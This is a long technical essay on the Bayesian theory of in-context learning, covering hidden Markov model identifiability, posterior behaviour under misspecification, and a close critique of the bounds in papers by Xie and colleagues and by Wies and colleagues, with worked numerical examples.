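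Doob's theorem excludes a set of concepts with total prior probability zero. If the list of concepts is finite and each has positive prior probability, that set contains none of them, so the theorem covers them all. The exclusion matters more for continuous families. Critics have pointed out that the theorem holds even if the prior puts all its mass on a single concept, although the posterior is then consistent only at that concept. Miller replies that a sensible prior makes the excluded set small, since with finitely many parameters and a density that is positive everywhere, the posterior can be inconsistent only on a set of zero volume. He concedes that the theorem can't be used to determine whether a particular concept belongs to the excluded set, and that the set can be very large with infinitely many parameters.

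According to *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits* (2016), early examples of such failures convinced many statisticians that Bayesian methods were unfit for problems with infinitely many parameters, at least if they wanted a guarantee for each possible truth. Lorraine Schwartz's theorem of 1965 offers such a guarantee. It requires that tests can separate the truth from distributions outside a neighbourhood of it, and that the prior gives positive probability to the set of distributions within any given KL divergence of the truth, however small. The theorem therefore allows hypotheses arbitrarily close to the true one, which Condition 1 prohibits. It can allow them because the posterior only has to settle on a neighbourhood of the truth, whereas Xie and colleagues' Theorem 1 needs it to settle on a single concept.

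*Robust Control under Stationary Ambiguity* (2026) restates Doob's theorem for a hidden quantity that stays fixed while data accumulate, and adds that the posterior variance of a function of that quantity tends to zero. The concept behind a document also stays fixed, so the theorem applies if the concept is identifiable. Hidden Markov models can fail this requirement.

### Hidden Markov models that produce the same text

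Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, call a model strictly identifiable if different parameters always give different distributions over what we observe. By this definition, no hidden Markov model with two or more states is identifiable, because renaming the states changes the parameters but not the distribution over text. With r states there are r! labellings, so a three-state model has six equivalent versions. Allman and colleagues therefore count a model as identifiable if its parameters are unique up to relabelling. Under a prior that treats the labels alike, the posterior never favours one labelling over another.

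Relabelling is less of a problem if all concepts share the same emission probabilities, because renaming a state would then change which tokens it emits. States with identical emissions can still be relabelled, and they can also cause a more serious failure.

Take a model with two tokens and three states. State A always emits a, and states B and C always emit b. The transition probabilities are as follows, where x can be any number from 0 to 0.8:

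| From | to A | to B | to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | x | 0.8 − x |
| B | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

After an a, the next token is b with probability x + (0.8 − x) = 0.8. After a b, the next token is a with probability 0.8, whether the hidden state is B or C. The tokens therefore follow a two-state Markov chain that doesn't depend on x. For example, if the text begins with a, the next three tokens are b, b, a with probability 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128 for every x. If we treat each x as a separate concept and start every document at A, all the concepts give the same distribution over texts, so the posterior over x stays equal to the prior however long the text is. An observer who sees only tokens could merge B and C into one state.

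*Finite state space non parametric Hidden Markov Models are in general identifiable* (Gassiat, Cleynen and Robin, 2013) gives two conditions that prevent this for a stationary chain with a known number of states. First, the transition matrix must have full rank, meaning no row is a weighted sum of the others. Second, the states' emission distributions must be linearly independent, meaning none is a weighted sum of the others. If both hold, the distribution of three consecutive tokens determines the transitions and emissions, up to relabelling of the states. The example breaks both conditions, because B and C have the same transition row and the same emissions.

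To see why three tokens are enough, condition on the middle hidden state. The tokens before and after it are then independent of each other and of the middle token. The joint distribution of the three tokens is therefore a sum with one term for each possible middle state, and each term is a product of three separate distributions. A theorem of Joseph Kruskal's from the 1970s shows when such a sum can be split into products in only one way. For each of the three positions, write the r distributions as rows of a matrix and let I be the largest number such that every set of I rows is linearly independent. The split is unique, up to the order of the terms, if

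I₁ + I₂ + I₃ ≥ 2r + 2.

Under the two conditions that Gassiat and colleagues impose, all three numbers equal r, so the left side is 3r, which is enough whenever r is at least 2. Two tokens are not enough, because a table of joint probabilities for two variables with two or more hidden classes can always be split in more than one way, so Kruskal's theorem has no two-way counterpart. *Minimax adaptive estimation of nonparametric hidden Markov models* (2015) likewise states that three consecutive observations are necessary and sufficient for identification.

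The emission distributions can't be linearly independent if there are more states than tokens. Allman and colleagues get around this by grouping the tokens before and after a hidden state into longer blocks, which have more possible values. With r states and κ tokens in the vocabulary, they show that 2k + 1 consecutive tokens suffice for almost all parameters, as long as

C(k + κ − 1, κ − 1) ≥ r,

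where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m items from n. With 100 states and a vocabulary of 50, k = 2 is enough, because C(51, 49) is 1,275, so five tokens determine the model. With a vocabulary of only two tokens, the same 100 states could require 199.

"Almost all" here means that the exceptions have zero volume in the space of parameters, a property that Allman and colleagues call generic identifiability. The example with x is one of the exceptions. Suppose C moved to A with probability 0.5, and to B and C with probability 0.25 each, and nothing else changed. After the string a, b, the probability that a comes next would be 0.5 + 0.375x. That is 0.575 for x = 0.2 and 0.725 for x = 0.6, so one could infer x from long texts. B and C would still have identical emissions, so the conditions of Gassiat and colleagues are sufficient but not necessary.

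Generic identifiability is reassuring when the parameters can take any values. It is less so for a designed family, because the design may restrict the parameters to a small set where identifiability fails. Allman and colleagues raise this worry about models with fixed class proportions, and prove separately that their result still holds for those models. The theory of Xie and colleagues imposes such a restriction. Under their Assumption 1, two or more delimiter states would have identical emissions, so the three-token theorem wouldn't apply. Their concepts may still be identifiable, but showing this would take a different argument.

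### Recovering the list of concepts

So far, the observer has known every candidate concept and only had to work out which one produced the text. Recovering the concepts themselves from a pretraining corpus is harder, because the corpus doesn't come with a list of them.

Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, work out both problems for a simple model with D topics, each a random distribution over a vocabulary of K tokens. Each document picks a topic at random and draws T tokens from it independently. For an observer who knows the D topics, the probability of each wrong topic falls exponentially with the number of tokens seen, at a rate equal to its KL divergence from the right one. For two random topics, this divergence averages 1 − 1/K nats per token. With a vocabulary of 64 tokens and 8,192 topics, about nine tokens are enough to identify the topic,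 since ruling out the 8,191 wrong ones takes about ln 8,191 ≈ 9.0 nats. Cagnetta and Christensen call this estimate heuristic because it assumes that most pairs of topics are about the average distance apart. Their rigorous bound depends on the closest pair and can require many more tokens.

An observer who has only the corpus must estimate D(K − 1) parameters, which is 516,096 in the same example. Compared with an observer who knows the topics, the average extra log loss per token is about D(K − 1)/(2NT) nats for N training documents. This extra loss is small only when the training tokens greatly outnumber the parameters. With documents of 128 tokens, it takes about 4,000 documents to have one token per parameter. One-layer transformers that Cagnetta and Christensen trained on such documents also learned the topics with training data on this scale. Identifying a topic from a known list thus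 takes a number of tokens that grows with the logarithm of D, while learning the list takes a number proportional to D.

Identifying the topics also requires a minimum document length, however many documents there are. If there are no more topics than tokens in the vocabulary, Kruskal's theorem again implies that documents of three tokens identify the topics, up to relabelling and apart from exceptional cases. For 8,192 topics and a vocabulary of 64 tokens, Cagnetta and Christensen derive a sufficient length of seven tokens.

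When documents are too short, different mixtures of concepts can produce the same distribution of documents. Suppose each document consists of two flips of one coin. In one world, half the documents come from a coin that lands heads 25% of the time and half from one that lands heads 75% of the time. In another world, 20% come from a coin that always lands tails and 80% from one that lands heads 62.5% of the time. Both worlds produce two heads with probability 0.3125, two tails with probability 0.3125, and each mixed result with probability 0.1875, so even an infinite corpus wouldn't be enough to tell them apart.

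Suppose a new document starts with heads. Someone who believes in the first world gives the 75% coin a posterior probability of 0.75, while someone who believes in the second is certain of the 62.5% coin. Both forecast heads on the second flip with probability 0.625. The posterior over concepts therefore depends on which list of concepts we choose, even when the text and the forecasts are the same. Three flips would distinguish the two worlds, because three heads in a row have probability 0.219 in the first and 0.195 in the second.

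Xie and colleagues assume that the language model fits the mixture exactly. This requires the model to assign the right probabilities to text, which it can do without having the right list of concepts. Their θ* is a concept on the theorist's list, and the theorem would apply equally to any other list that gives the same mixture and satisfies the assumptions.

### Choosing among decompositions

Longer documents remove only some of this freedom. Allman and colleagues note that if two concepts have the same law, shifting prior weight from one to the other doesn't change the mixture. The same mixture can also be decomposed into different sets of concepts. For example, we might choose coin A (75% heads) or coin B (25% heads) with equal probability, then flip it forever. We could treat the whole mixture as one concept, or treat each infinite sequence of heads and tails as its own concept, with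 the mixture as the prior over them. The posterior predictive is the same in each case because it depends only on the mixture.

*Bayesian Representation of Stochastic Processes under Learning* (Jackson, Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1999) proposes two requirements that narrow the choice of concepts. The concepts must be learnable, meaning that someone who starts with the mixture and watches the process eventually forecasts almost as well as someone who knows the concept. They must also be sufficient for prediction, meaning that past data doesn't help someone who knows the concept forecast the distant future.

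Coins A and B are each learnable and sufficient. The whole mixture is trivially learnable but isn't sufficient, because past flips show which coin is in use. The individual sequences are sufficient, because each one fixes the entire future, but they aren't learnable, because past flips don't reveal the next one.

Jackson and his co-authors prove that a decomposition with both properties exists if the process satisfies an asymptotic mixing condition, which roughly requires that the past's influence on the distant future fades once the concept is fixed. They construct it by conditioning on the tail events of the process, the events that no finite number of observations can affect, such as whether the long-run frequency of heads is 75%. The decomposition is asymptotically unique, meaning that any other with the two properties must come to resemble it in the long run. The result weakens de Finetti's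 classical theorem, which assumes that the order of the observations doesn't matter and concludes that the process is a mixture of independent, identically distributed ones.

The result gives "the concepts behind the text" a meaning that doesn't depend on how a theorist writes down the mixture. Its concepts are fairly coarse because they include only what remains relevant forever, so a topic that a document abandons after a paragraph would not count. Since the theorem concerns an infinite process, it can't distinguish between lists of concepts that agree on all documents of the length used in training.

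### What extra structure adds

Other recent theorems get uniqueness from additional information about the data. In *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) study linear regression tasks and want to recover the low-dimensional subspace that contains every task's coefficient vector w. Each example in a task consists of an input x and an output y, which equals the inner product of w and x plus noise.

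The additional information is which examples belong to the same task. Averaging the product xy over a task's examples and correcting for the known covariance of the inputs gives that task's coefficient vector. Two tasks with different directions determine a plane, and r linearly independent tasks determine an r-dimensional subspace. The coordinate axes within the subspace remain arbitrary, because rotating them and adjusting the tasks' coordinates to match leaves every prediction unchanged.

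If we pool the examples without task labels, positive and negative coefficients cancel and the average of xy is zero. Tang and colleagues conclude that this average can't identify the subspace by itself. In their Gaussian model with constant noise, however, the average of y²xxᵀ over the same pooled data does depend on the subspace, because outputs vary more for inputs that lie along it. Task labels therefore let us use a simpler statistic than unlabelled data would require.

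*Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (Zheng, Xie and Zhang, 2025) uses another kind of label, the known class of each observation, such as "shark" or "turtle". A concept here is a hidden numerical feature of an observation, such as how sleek an animal's body is. If the classes differ enough in which concepts they involve, the data determine all the class-dependent concepts up to their order and a rescaling of each, which may be nonlinear. For example, if sharks and turtles both involve "ocean" but only turtles involve "shell", comparing the two classes separates "shell" from the concepts that sharks involve. The theorem doesn't assume any particular family of distributions.

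The result assumes that the observation is an invertible function of the concepts, so someone who knew the function could recover all of them from a single complete observation. In contrast, many concepts can produce the same short prompt. The result therefore concerns how to recover concepts from a labelled dataset, and doesn't help with inferring θ* from a prompt.

*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) models written solutions to reasoning problems as the product of a hierarchy of hidden choices, including which operation to apply and which earlier result to use. The paper proves that the distribution of solutions, given the problems, determines the hidden choices up to relabelling. Two of the conditions for this result are that different choices leave different observable signatures and that only a few choices are plausible in each context. For example,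 the line after 2(x + 3) = 14 shows whether the writer divided or expanded first. States B and C in the earlier hidden Markov model have no such signatures, because they emit the same token and lead to the same continuations.

The theorem also requires the full distribution of solutions, which ordinary training data may not supply. Kong and colleagues consider supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from worked solutions, and suppose that the training set only ever includes certain valid solutions to each problem. A true distribution that contains the missing solutions would then produce the same training data as one that doesn't. If the missing solutions have an average probability of 10%, the absolute differences in probability between the two distributions add up to 0.2. More examples from the same source can't reduce that gap. According to Kong and colleagues, reinforcement learning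 can, because the model generates its own solutions and may find some of the missing ones if it already produces them occasionally and they earn more reward than the alternatives.

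## Why the condition is a threshold: prompts that no concept would generate

If a prompt were one long document from θ*, the posterior would concentrate on θ* without a minimum amount of evidence per example. With a finite list of stationary ergodic concepts with different laws and positive prior probabilities, a long enough document rules out every rival, however similar. Condition 1 requires more because a prompt isn't a document from θ*.

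The expected log-likelihood ratio is guaranteed to favour θ* only when θ* generated the text. Suppose that after a nationality, a line break has probability 0.01 under θ* and 0.2 under a rival, θ′. Each line break at such a point favours the rival by ln(0.2/0.01), or 3.00 nats. In θ*'s own documents, this happens one time in a hundred. The other 99 times, the text continues, which favours θ* by ln(0.99/0.8), or 0.21 nats. The average is 0.18 nats in favour of θ*, and it can't be negative because it is the KL divergence between the two concepts' probabilities of a break. But in a prompt made of names and nationalities, a line break follows every nationality, and each break favours the rival by 3.00 nats.

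Under the assumptions of Xie and colleagues, θ* can't reliably generate prompts in this format. The prompt always has a delimiter after the kth token of an example, but every transition has positive probability under θ*, so a delimiter is never certain there. The Bayesian model is therefore misspecified, meaning that no hypothesis in its class generated the data. Their Assumption 4, "well-specification", still holds, because it requires only that θ* belong to Θ. Xie and colleagues leave results under misspecification to future work, but statisticians have studied the problem since the 1960s.

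### The concept with the highest long-run likelihood

Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, consider independent observations from a distribution P₀ that may lie outside the model. They prove that, under suitable conditions, the posterior concentrates near the hypotheses P that minimise the KL divergence KL(P₀‖P). This happens because the average log-likelihood of P tends to its expected value under P₀, which is highest where the divergence is lowest.

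Their theorem doesn't apply directly to prompts, whose likelihood under a concept isn't a product over examples. With a finite list of concepts, a direct argument gives the same kind of result. Define the long-run log-likelihood per example as

ℓ(θ) = lim (1/n) ln p(S_n | θ), as n tends to infinity.

For a hidden Markov model, each example and its delimiter correspond to a matrix whose entries are the probabilities of going from one hidden state to another while emitting those tokens. The likelihood of the prompt comes from multiplying n independent random matrices. If all transition probabilities are positive, a theorem of Furstenberg and Kesten ensures that the log likelihood under θ, divided by n, tends to a limit ℓ(θ). The log odds of θ against θ*, divided by n, then tend to ℓ(θ) − ℓ(θ*). Whatever the prior odds, the posterior therefore concentrates on the concept with the highest ℓ,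 which may not be θ*.

To compare this criterion with Condition 1, define the mismatch cost of a concept as

m(θ) = E[ln p(O | θ)] − ℓ(θ),

where O is an example from the prompt distribution. This is the log-probability that θ loses per example because the examples come joined by delimiters instead of each starting a fresh document. It follows that ℓ(θ*) is higher than ℓ(θ) if and only if

E[ln (p(O | θ*) / p(O | θ))] > m(θ*) − m(θ).

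The left side is the evidence for θ* within each example, and the right side is the extra mismatch penalty for θ*. Condition 1 replaces the mismatch penalties with worst-case bounds. In the exact criterion, a penalty that all concepts share has no effect.

Two concepts can also tie for the highest ℓ. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, shows that the posterior concentrates on a set that may contain several hypotheses, and that it need not converge within that set. Suppose someone flips a fair coin, but the only hypotheses are that heads has probability 0.75 or 0.25. The odds in favour of 0.75 are 3 to the power of heads minus tails. After a hundred flips, the difference is typically about ten either way, which gives odds of about 59,000 to 1 for one of the two wrong hypotheses. The difference also returns to zero infinitely often, so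 the posterior keeps swinging between the two hypotheses. Berk (1970), in *Consistency a Posteriori*, gives conditions under which the posterior does converge to a single point.

Infinite families of concepts need further assumptions. In *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013) use examples to show that a version of Schwartz's condition on the prior, centred on the closest available distribution instead of the truth, isn't enough by itself. Kleijn and van der Vaart combine a condition on the prior with a limit on the model's complexity.

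### A prompt that leads to the wrong concept

As a numerical illustration, let θ* be the biography concept and θ′ the trade directory concept, with equal prior probabilities. Biographies are running prose, so a line break after a nationality has probability 0.01. Directories have short entries on separate lines, so the probability is 0.2. Both concepts start a new line in the same way. A step from a name to a nationality again favours the biography concept by ln 8, or 2.08 nats, which we round down to 2 nats per example.

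Each example then adds 2 nats in favour of the biography concept, while its line break adds 3.00 nats in favour of the directory, so the directory gains about 1 nat per example. After five examples its odds are 20⁵/e¹⁰, or about 145 to 1. In the earlier transition table, a nationality follows a name with probability 0.8 under the biography concept and 0.1 under the directory, so the forecast changes as follows.

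| Examples in the prompt | Odds in favour of the directory | Probability of a nationality after the next name |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 0.450 |
| 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 0.289 |
| 2 | 7.3 to 1 | 0.184 |
| 5 | 145 to 1 | 0.105 |
| 10 | 21,000 to 1 | 0.100 |

Each example shows a name followed by a nationality, yet makes the model less likely to predict a nationality. More examples of the same kind can't help, because their format is stronger evidence against θ* than their content is for it.

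This doesn't contradict the theorem of Xie and colleagues, because the prompt fails Condition 1. Here c₂/c₁ is at least 20, and the proof counts ln(c₂/c₁) twice, so ε_delim is at least 5.99 nats, but the actual difference in mismatch penalty is 3.00 nats. If each example provided 4 nats of evidence, the posterior would concentrate on the biography concept even though Condition 1 still failed.

A different delimiter would change the outcome. Suppose a semicolon after a nationality has probability 0.05 under both concepts and otherwise plays the same role as the line break. The delimiters then cancel out, and five examples give odds of e¹⁰, or about 22,000 to 1, for the biography concept. Xie and colleagues list the choice of delimiter among the sources of mismatch. They also cite earlier findings that fine-tuning on text in a prompt format improved performance on prompts without examples,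 and that better prompt templates improved fine-tuning on a few examples.

Their synthetic experiments include a milder case. When they made the transitions between hidden states less random, a model's accuracy with a few examples was lower than with none, but could recover as they added more. They suggest that the distracting structure of the prompt caused the initial drop. Accuracy could recover in this way if the penalty occurred only once, or if it were smaller than the evidence in each example. In the biography example, the penalty recurs with every line break and exceeds the evidence, so accuracy never recovers.

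The concept with the highest ℓ can also be a harmless substitute for θ*. If we added a third concept whose documents list people and their nationalities, one per line, it would lose little likelihood on the line breaks and fit the examples well, so the posterior would move to it. Its predictions after a name would be as useful as those of θ*, or better. Kleijn and van der Vaart have a comparable result for regression, where the posterior can converge to the correct regression function even if a Bayesian wrongly assumes normal errors. Misspecification does harm when the closest hypothesis is wrong about the quantity someone wants to predict.

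### Linear growth of the KL divergence

Xie and colleagues describe prompts as sequences with low probability under the pretraining distribution. How fast that probability falls determines whether one common kind of guarantee is available.

The mixture contains the term p(θ*) p(text | θ*), where θ* is the concept that generated the document, so it gives every string at least p(θ*) times the probability that θ* gives it. This property is called domination, and it can guarantee good predictions even if nobody can identify the concept. It also means that the KL divergence from θ* to the mixture is at most ln(1/p(θ*)), however long the document is. With two equally probable concepts, the limit is 0.69 nats.

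No such limit exists for the prompts above. The KL divergence between the prompt process and the mixture is again a sum with one term per token, the expected divergence between the two forecasts. Where an example ends, the prompt process gives the delimiter probability 1, so the term is the expected value of −ln q, where q is the mixture's probability for the delimiter. Since the mixture's forecast is an average of the concepts' forecasts, q can't exceed b, the highest probability that any concept gives to a delimiter at that point. The remaining terms are never negative, so for n examples

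KL(prompt process ‖ mixture) ≥ n ln(1/b).

In the example with the biography and directory concepts, b is 0.2, so the divergence is at least 1.61 nats per example, or 161 nats after a hundred examples. Domination by the mixture with a fixed constant w would limit the total divergence to ln(1/w), but the divergence exceeds any such limit once the prompt is long enough.

Xie and colleagues' assumptions usually imply the same linear growth. Under θ*, the delimiter has probability below 1 because other transitions have positive probability. Under a rival, each delimiter state has probability below c₂, so their total probability is below 1 if c₂ times the number of delimiter states is below 1. The growth is also at most linear, because θ* has positive prior probability and its loss per example is bounded.

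Both the growth and the failure of domination depend on which concepts are on the list. If one concept's documents consisted of independent examples in the prompt's format, the mixture would dominate the prompt process. Lists and quizzes in a training corpus might come close to such documents.

A model can still answer well when its loss grows linearly. The bound above counts only the loss at the delimiters, which the task doesn't require the model to predict, so a model could lose 1.61 nats at every line break and still predict every nationality correctly. But linear growth rules out a proof by domination, so a theorem about such prompts needs some other assumption.

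### A guarantee for finitely many examples

*The Learnability of In-Context Learning* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2023) keeps the idea of a posterior that settles on θ* and gives a bound for a finite number of examples. The concepts in its mixture must satisfy the paper's assumptions but need not be hidden Markov models. Each example is a string of T tokens, the last of which is the label. The concept θ* generates each string as if at the start of a document, so the prompt has no start distribution of its own.

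They make four assumptions. Their constants c₁, c₂ and c₃ have different meanings from those in Condition 1, and the rest of this discussion uses their definitions.

1. A training algorithm can bring the model's next-token probabilities within any chosen error of the mixture's, in every context. The number of training documents it needs is polynomial in the inverse of the error and of the probability of failure.
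2. Under every concept, two strings s₁ and s₂ on either side of a delimiter are nearly independent: c₁ ≤ p(s₁, delimiter) p(s₂) / p(s₁, delimiter, s₂) ≤ 1/c₁.
3. Under every concept, every token has probability above c₂ after any text.
4. Every concept has prior probability of at least c₃.

The training assumption is demanding because it must hold "in every context". If the mixture's probability for prompts falls exponentially with the number of examples, a corpus will contain almost nothing that resembles a long prompt. A low average loss on ordinary documents then provides little evidence about the model's error on prompts, which Wies and colleagues assume is also small.

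Let Δ_KL be the smallest KL divergence, over a whole example, from θ* to any other concept. Lemma 1 requires

Δ_KL > 8 ln(1/(c₁c₂)).

Then for any rival θ and any positive ε and δ, the likelihood ratio p(prompt | θ) / p(prompt | θ*) is below ε with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that the number of examples is at least the larger of

16 T² ln(1/δ) ln²(1/c₂) / Δ_KL² and 2 ln(1/ε) / (Δ_KL − 8 ln(1/(c₁c₂))).

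The expression with T² ensures that chance fluctuations are small compared with the expected evidence, and the other ensures that the remaining evidence is enough to push the ratio below ε. Wies and colleagues describe the required number as polynomial in T, ln(1/δ), ln(1/ε), ln(1/(c₁c₂)) and 1/Δ_KL.

That description doesn't quite match the paper's formula, which grows without limit as Δ_KL approaches the threshold. We can fix this with a small change to the proof, allowing fluctuations to cancel only a quarter of the expected evidence instead of half. This doubles the coefficient 16, but the second expression becomes 4 ln(1/ε)/Δ_KL, which doesn't rise sharply near the threshold.

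The lemma concerns the posterior, and their Theorems 1 and 2 use it to derive results about answers. Let Δ be how much more probable one answer to a test input truly is than another. Theorem 1 shows that, with enough examples, the corresponding difference in the mixture's forecast exceeds Δ/2 − (1 − c₁²) with high probability. Theorem 2 also requires the best answer in every task to be more probable than any other by at least 4(1 − c₁²). The model's error rate then comes within any chosen distance of the lowest possible rate.

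This margin requirement requires adjacent passages to be almost independent. A difference between two probabilities can't exceed 1, so c₁ must be at least 0.866. If "Polish" has probability 0.6 and the runner-up 0.3, c₁ must be at least 0.962. Text before a delimiter can then change the probability of any string after it by at most about 4%. Wies and colleagues argue that consecutive paragraphs are not highly dependent once the concept is fixed, but their assumption covers every pair of strings. If a new document starts with a given person's name with probability 0.001, and a preceding paragraph about that person raises this to 0.1, c₁ is at most 0.01. To satisfy the assumption, the concept itself would have to specify the person.

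### The missing factor of 8

In the preprint, Theorem 2 requires only that the KL divergence exceed ln(1/(c₁c₂)), without the factor of 8 in Lemma 1. The NeurIPS 2023 version by Wies and colleagues has the same wording. The proof relies on Theorem 1, which assumes the conditions of Lemma 1. It includes no argument for removing the factor, so Theorem 2 as proved needs the 8.

The factor comes from several loose bounds. The proof uses approximate independence to replace the prompt's likelihood with a product over examples, which introduces an error of up to ln(1/c₁) per example in either direction. Removing the delimiter adds up to ln(1/c₂), and correcting a possibly wrong label adds the same again. (The paper prints the delimiter inequality the wrong way round, but the next step uses the right bound.) Comparing two concepts doubles the total to 2 ln(1/c₁) + 4 ln(1/c₂), which the proof rounds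 up to 4 ln(1/(c₁c₂)). Reserving half of the expected evidence for chance fluctuations doubles the requirement again.

For prompts with correct labels, a more careful count gives a much lower threshold. The delimiter has probability at most 1 under a rival and more than c₂ under θ*, so it favours the rival by less than ln(1/c₂) per example. Approximate independence can add 2 ln(1/c₁). In the limit of many examples, fluctuations average out by the law of large numbers, so the threshold needs no margin for them. A divergence above ln(1/c₂) + 2 ln(1/c₁) is then enough for the posterior to concentrate on θ*. When c₁ is close to 1, this is almost the condition printed in Theorem 2, so that condition is nearly right for long prompts with correct labels, although the published proof doesn't show it.

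The published version also changed the definition of efficient learning. In the preprint, the numbers of training documents and prompt examples must be polynomial in 1/ε and 1/δ. In the published version, both must be polynomial in the logarithms of these quantities and of the number of tasks. The training assumption still gives only a polynomial bound in 1/ε and 1/δ, which can be far larger than a polynomial in the logarithms, so it doesn't meet the new definition. The change doesn't affect the bound on prompt examples in Lemma 1.

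### How much evidence the threshold requires

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, c₂ must be below 1/50,000, because the tokens' probabilities add up to 1. Even if c₁ is 1, Lemma 1 then requires more than 8 ln 50,000, or 86.6 nats per example. The threshold is higher in practice, because if c₂ were close to 1/50,000, every concept would give all tokens nearly equal probabilities and the concepts would hardly differ. Setting c₂ to one in a million lets the concepts differ more but raises the threshold to 110.5 nats.

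An example that provides 86.6 nats of evidence is about 4 × 10³⁷ times as probable under θ* as under the rival. Apart from the effect of the delimiters, one such example would normally be enough to identify the concept. The guarantee for many examples therefore covers only concepts so different that many examples are rarely needed.

The explicit bound is also far from tight. Suppose each example has 60 tokens and provides 2 nats per token, or 120 nats in total, with c₁ = 1 and c₂ = 10⁻⁶. For a 95% chance that the likelihood ratio falls below 0.01, the formula requires about 2,290 examples, or 137,000 tokens. Nearly all of these are needed because a single token could provide up to 13.8 nats of evidence for the wrong concept. If the evidence were spread evenly across tokens, a few examples would be enough.

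The assumptions also rule out short examples, whatever the vocabulary. Each token's probability lies between c₂ and 1 under every concept, so each token adds at most ln(1/c₂) nats to Δ_KL, for a total of at most T ln(1/c₂). Lemma 1 requires more than 8 ln(1/(c₁c₂)), which is at least 8 ln(1/c₂), so the example length T must be greater than 8. "Albert Einstein" followed by "German" is much too short. Xie and colleagues tested examples of 3, 5, 8 and 10 tokens on their synthetic dataset, and Lemma 1 can't apply to the first three lengths. Accuracy improved both with more examples and with longer ones.

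In the earlier illustration, the line break has probability 0.01 under the biography concept, so c₂ is at most 0.01 and Lemma 1 requires at least 36.8 nats per example. The delimiter part of Condition 1 alone requires 5.99 nats, and the exact difference in mismatch penalty is 3.00 nats.

### Randomly flipped labels

Wies and colleagues claim that Lemma 1 and their Theorem 1 still hold for prompts with randomly flipped labels, and they connect this to experiments in which random labels barely reduced accuracy. In the proof, replacing a wrong label with the correct one changes an example's likelihood by a factor of at most 1/c₂ under any concept. The threshold of 8 ln(1/(c₁c₂)) allows for this change, so the rest of the example still identifies θ*.

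The claim covers only concepts for which little of the evidence comes from the labels. A label is one token and contributes at most ln(1/c₂) to the KL divergence, which is less than an eighth of what the lemma requires. Two concepts that have the same input distribution and differ only in how they label the inputs therefore can't meet the threshold.

A footnote in the published version, absent from the preprint, qualifies the claim. According to the footnote, Theorem 1 also predicts sensitivity to labels when tasks differ mainly in their labels. But the theorem's conditions fail in that case, so it doesn't predict whether flipped labels would mislead the model.

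## Concepts that are close, share their inputs or contain one another

If concepts vary continuously, some always fail Condition 1. When the true coin is fair, for example, an alternative with heads probability 0.5 + a differs from it by only about 2a² nats per flip. Predictions based on such an alternative are also nearly right, and Xie and colleagues base the error bounds in Theorems 2 and 3 on this.

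### Concepts arbitrarily close to θ*

Let τ denote the threshold ε_start + ε_delim, and B the set of concepts that fail Condition 1. As the number of examples n grows, the weight of every concept outside B except θ* vanishes, so the limiting forecast is an average over θ* and the concepts in B. Each concept in B differs from the prompt distribution by at most τ nats over a whole example, so if an example has many tokens, the difference at a typical token must be small.

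The answer need not be a typical token, however, and a rival could differ from θ* only there. Theorem 2 excludes this with a continuity assumption. For every token after the first, it requires that near θ*

KL_j(θ*‖θ) ≈ ½ (θ − θ*)ᵀ I_j (θ − θ*),

where θ is now a vector of parameters. The matrix I_j is the Fisher information of the jth token, which measures how sharply that token's distribution changes as θ moves in each direction. For a coin with heads probability p, it is the single number 1/(p(1 − p)). That is 4 for a fair coin, which gives the 2a² above.

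The theorem also uses a condition number, γ. This is the largest eigenvalue of any of the matrices I_j divided by the smallest eigenvalue of any of them, so it compares the most sensitive token and direction with the least sensitive. Ignoring higher-order terms, the proof then has three steps:

1. Each token from the second to the kth contributes at least ½ λ_min ‖θ − θ*‖² nats, where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue. A concept in B has at most τ nats in total, so ‖θ − θ*‖² ≤ 2τ/((k − 1) λ_min).
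2. The answer token contributes at most ½ λ_max ‖θ − θ*‖², where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue. By the first step, this is at most γτ/(k − 1).
3. KL divergence is convex, so an average of forecasts is no further from the truth than the worst forecast in it. The bound therefore also covers the model's limiting forecast.

To turn this into a bound on wrong answers, Xie and colleagues use the function

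g(δ) = ½ [(1 − δ) ln(1 − δ) + (1 + δ) ln(1 + δ)].

The error rate exceeds the lowest possible one by at most g⁻¹(γτ/(k − 1)), up to a constant factor inside the brackets. For small δ, g(δ) is about δ²/2, so g⁻¹(x) is about √(2x), and the bound on the error rate falls only as 1/√k even though the KL divergence falls as 1/k. The paper instead describes g⁻¹ as roughly linear and concludes that the excess error falls roughly as 1/k. With the earlier threshold of 5.075 nats, γ = 1 and a constant factor of 1, the bound is 0.32 for examples of 101 tokens and 0.10 for examples of 1,001. For examples shorter than nine tokens there is no bound, because the value in the brackets is above ln 2, which g never exceeds.

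Theorem 3 does not require continuity or γ. It assumes the length of the test example is random, uniform between 2 and k, so the model has to predict a randomly chosen token. The average divergence over those k − 1 positions is at most τ/(k − 1), and the bound becomes g⁻¹(τ/(k − 1)). This guarantee covers only the average over positions, so the prediction at a particular position may be much worse. The examples in the prompt still all have length k, and Xie and colleagues leave this mismatch to future work.

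Both proofs also treat the test example as the start of a new document, although in the prompt it follows a delimiter. This makes no difference if every concept generates text after a delimiter exactly as it does at the start of a document. Otherwise, the proofs need another step, like the one Assumption 3 provides for Theorem 1.

Neither bound contains n, so adding examples with k fixed doesn't reduce either bound. In some cases it doesn't reduce the actual error either. Suppose each example consists of ten flips of a fair coin, and each delimiter adds 2a nats of evidence for a coin with heads probability 0.5 + a over the fair coin. The net evidence for that coin is then about 2a − 20a² nats per example, which is greatest at a = 0.05. The posterior therefore concentrates around a heads probability of 0.55, and more examples only concentrate it further. With a hundred flips per example, it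 concentrates around 0.505. The forecast's error in this case falls as 1/k, faster than the theorem guarantees, because the delimiter's effect changes smoothly with a.

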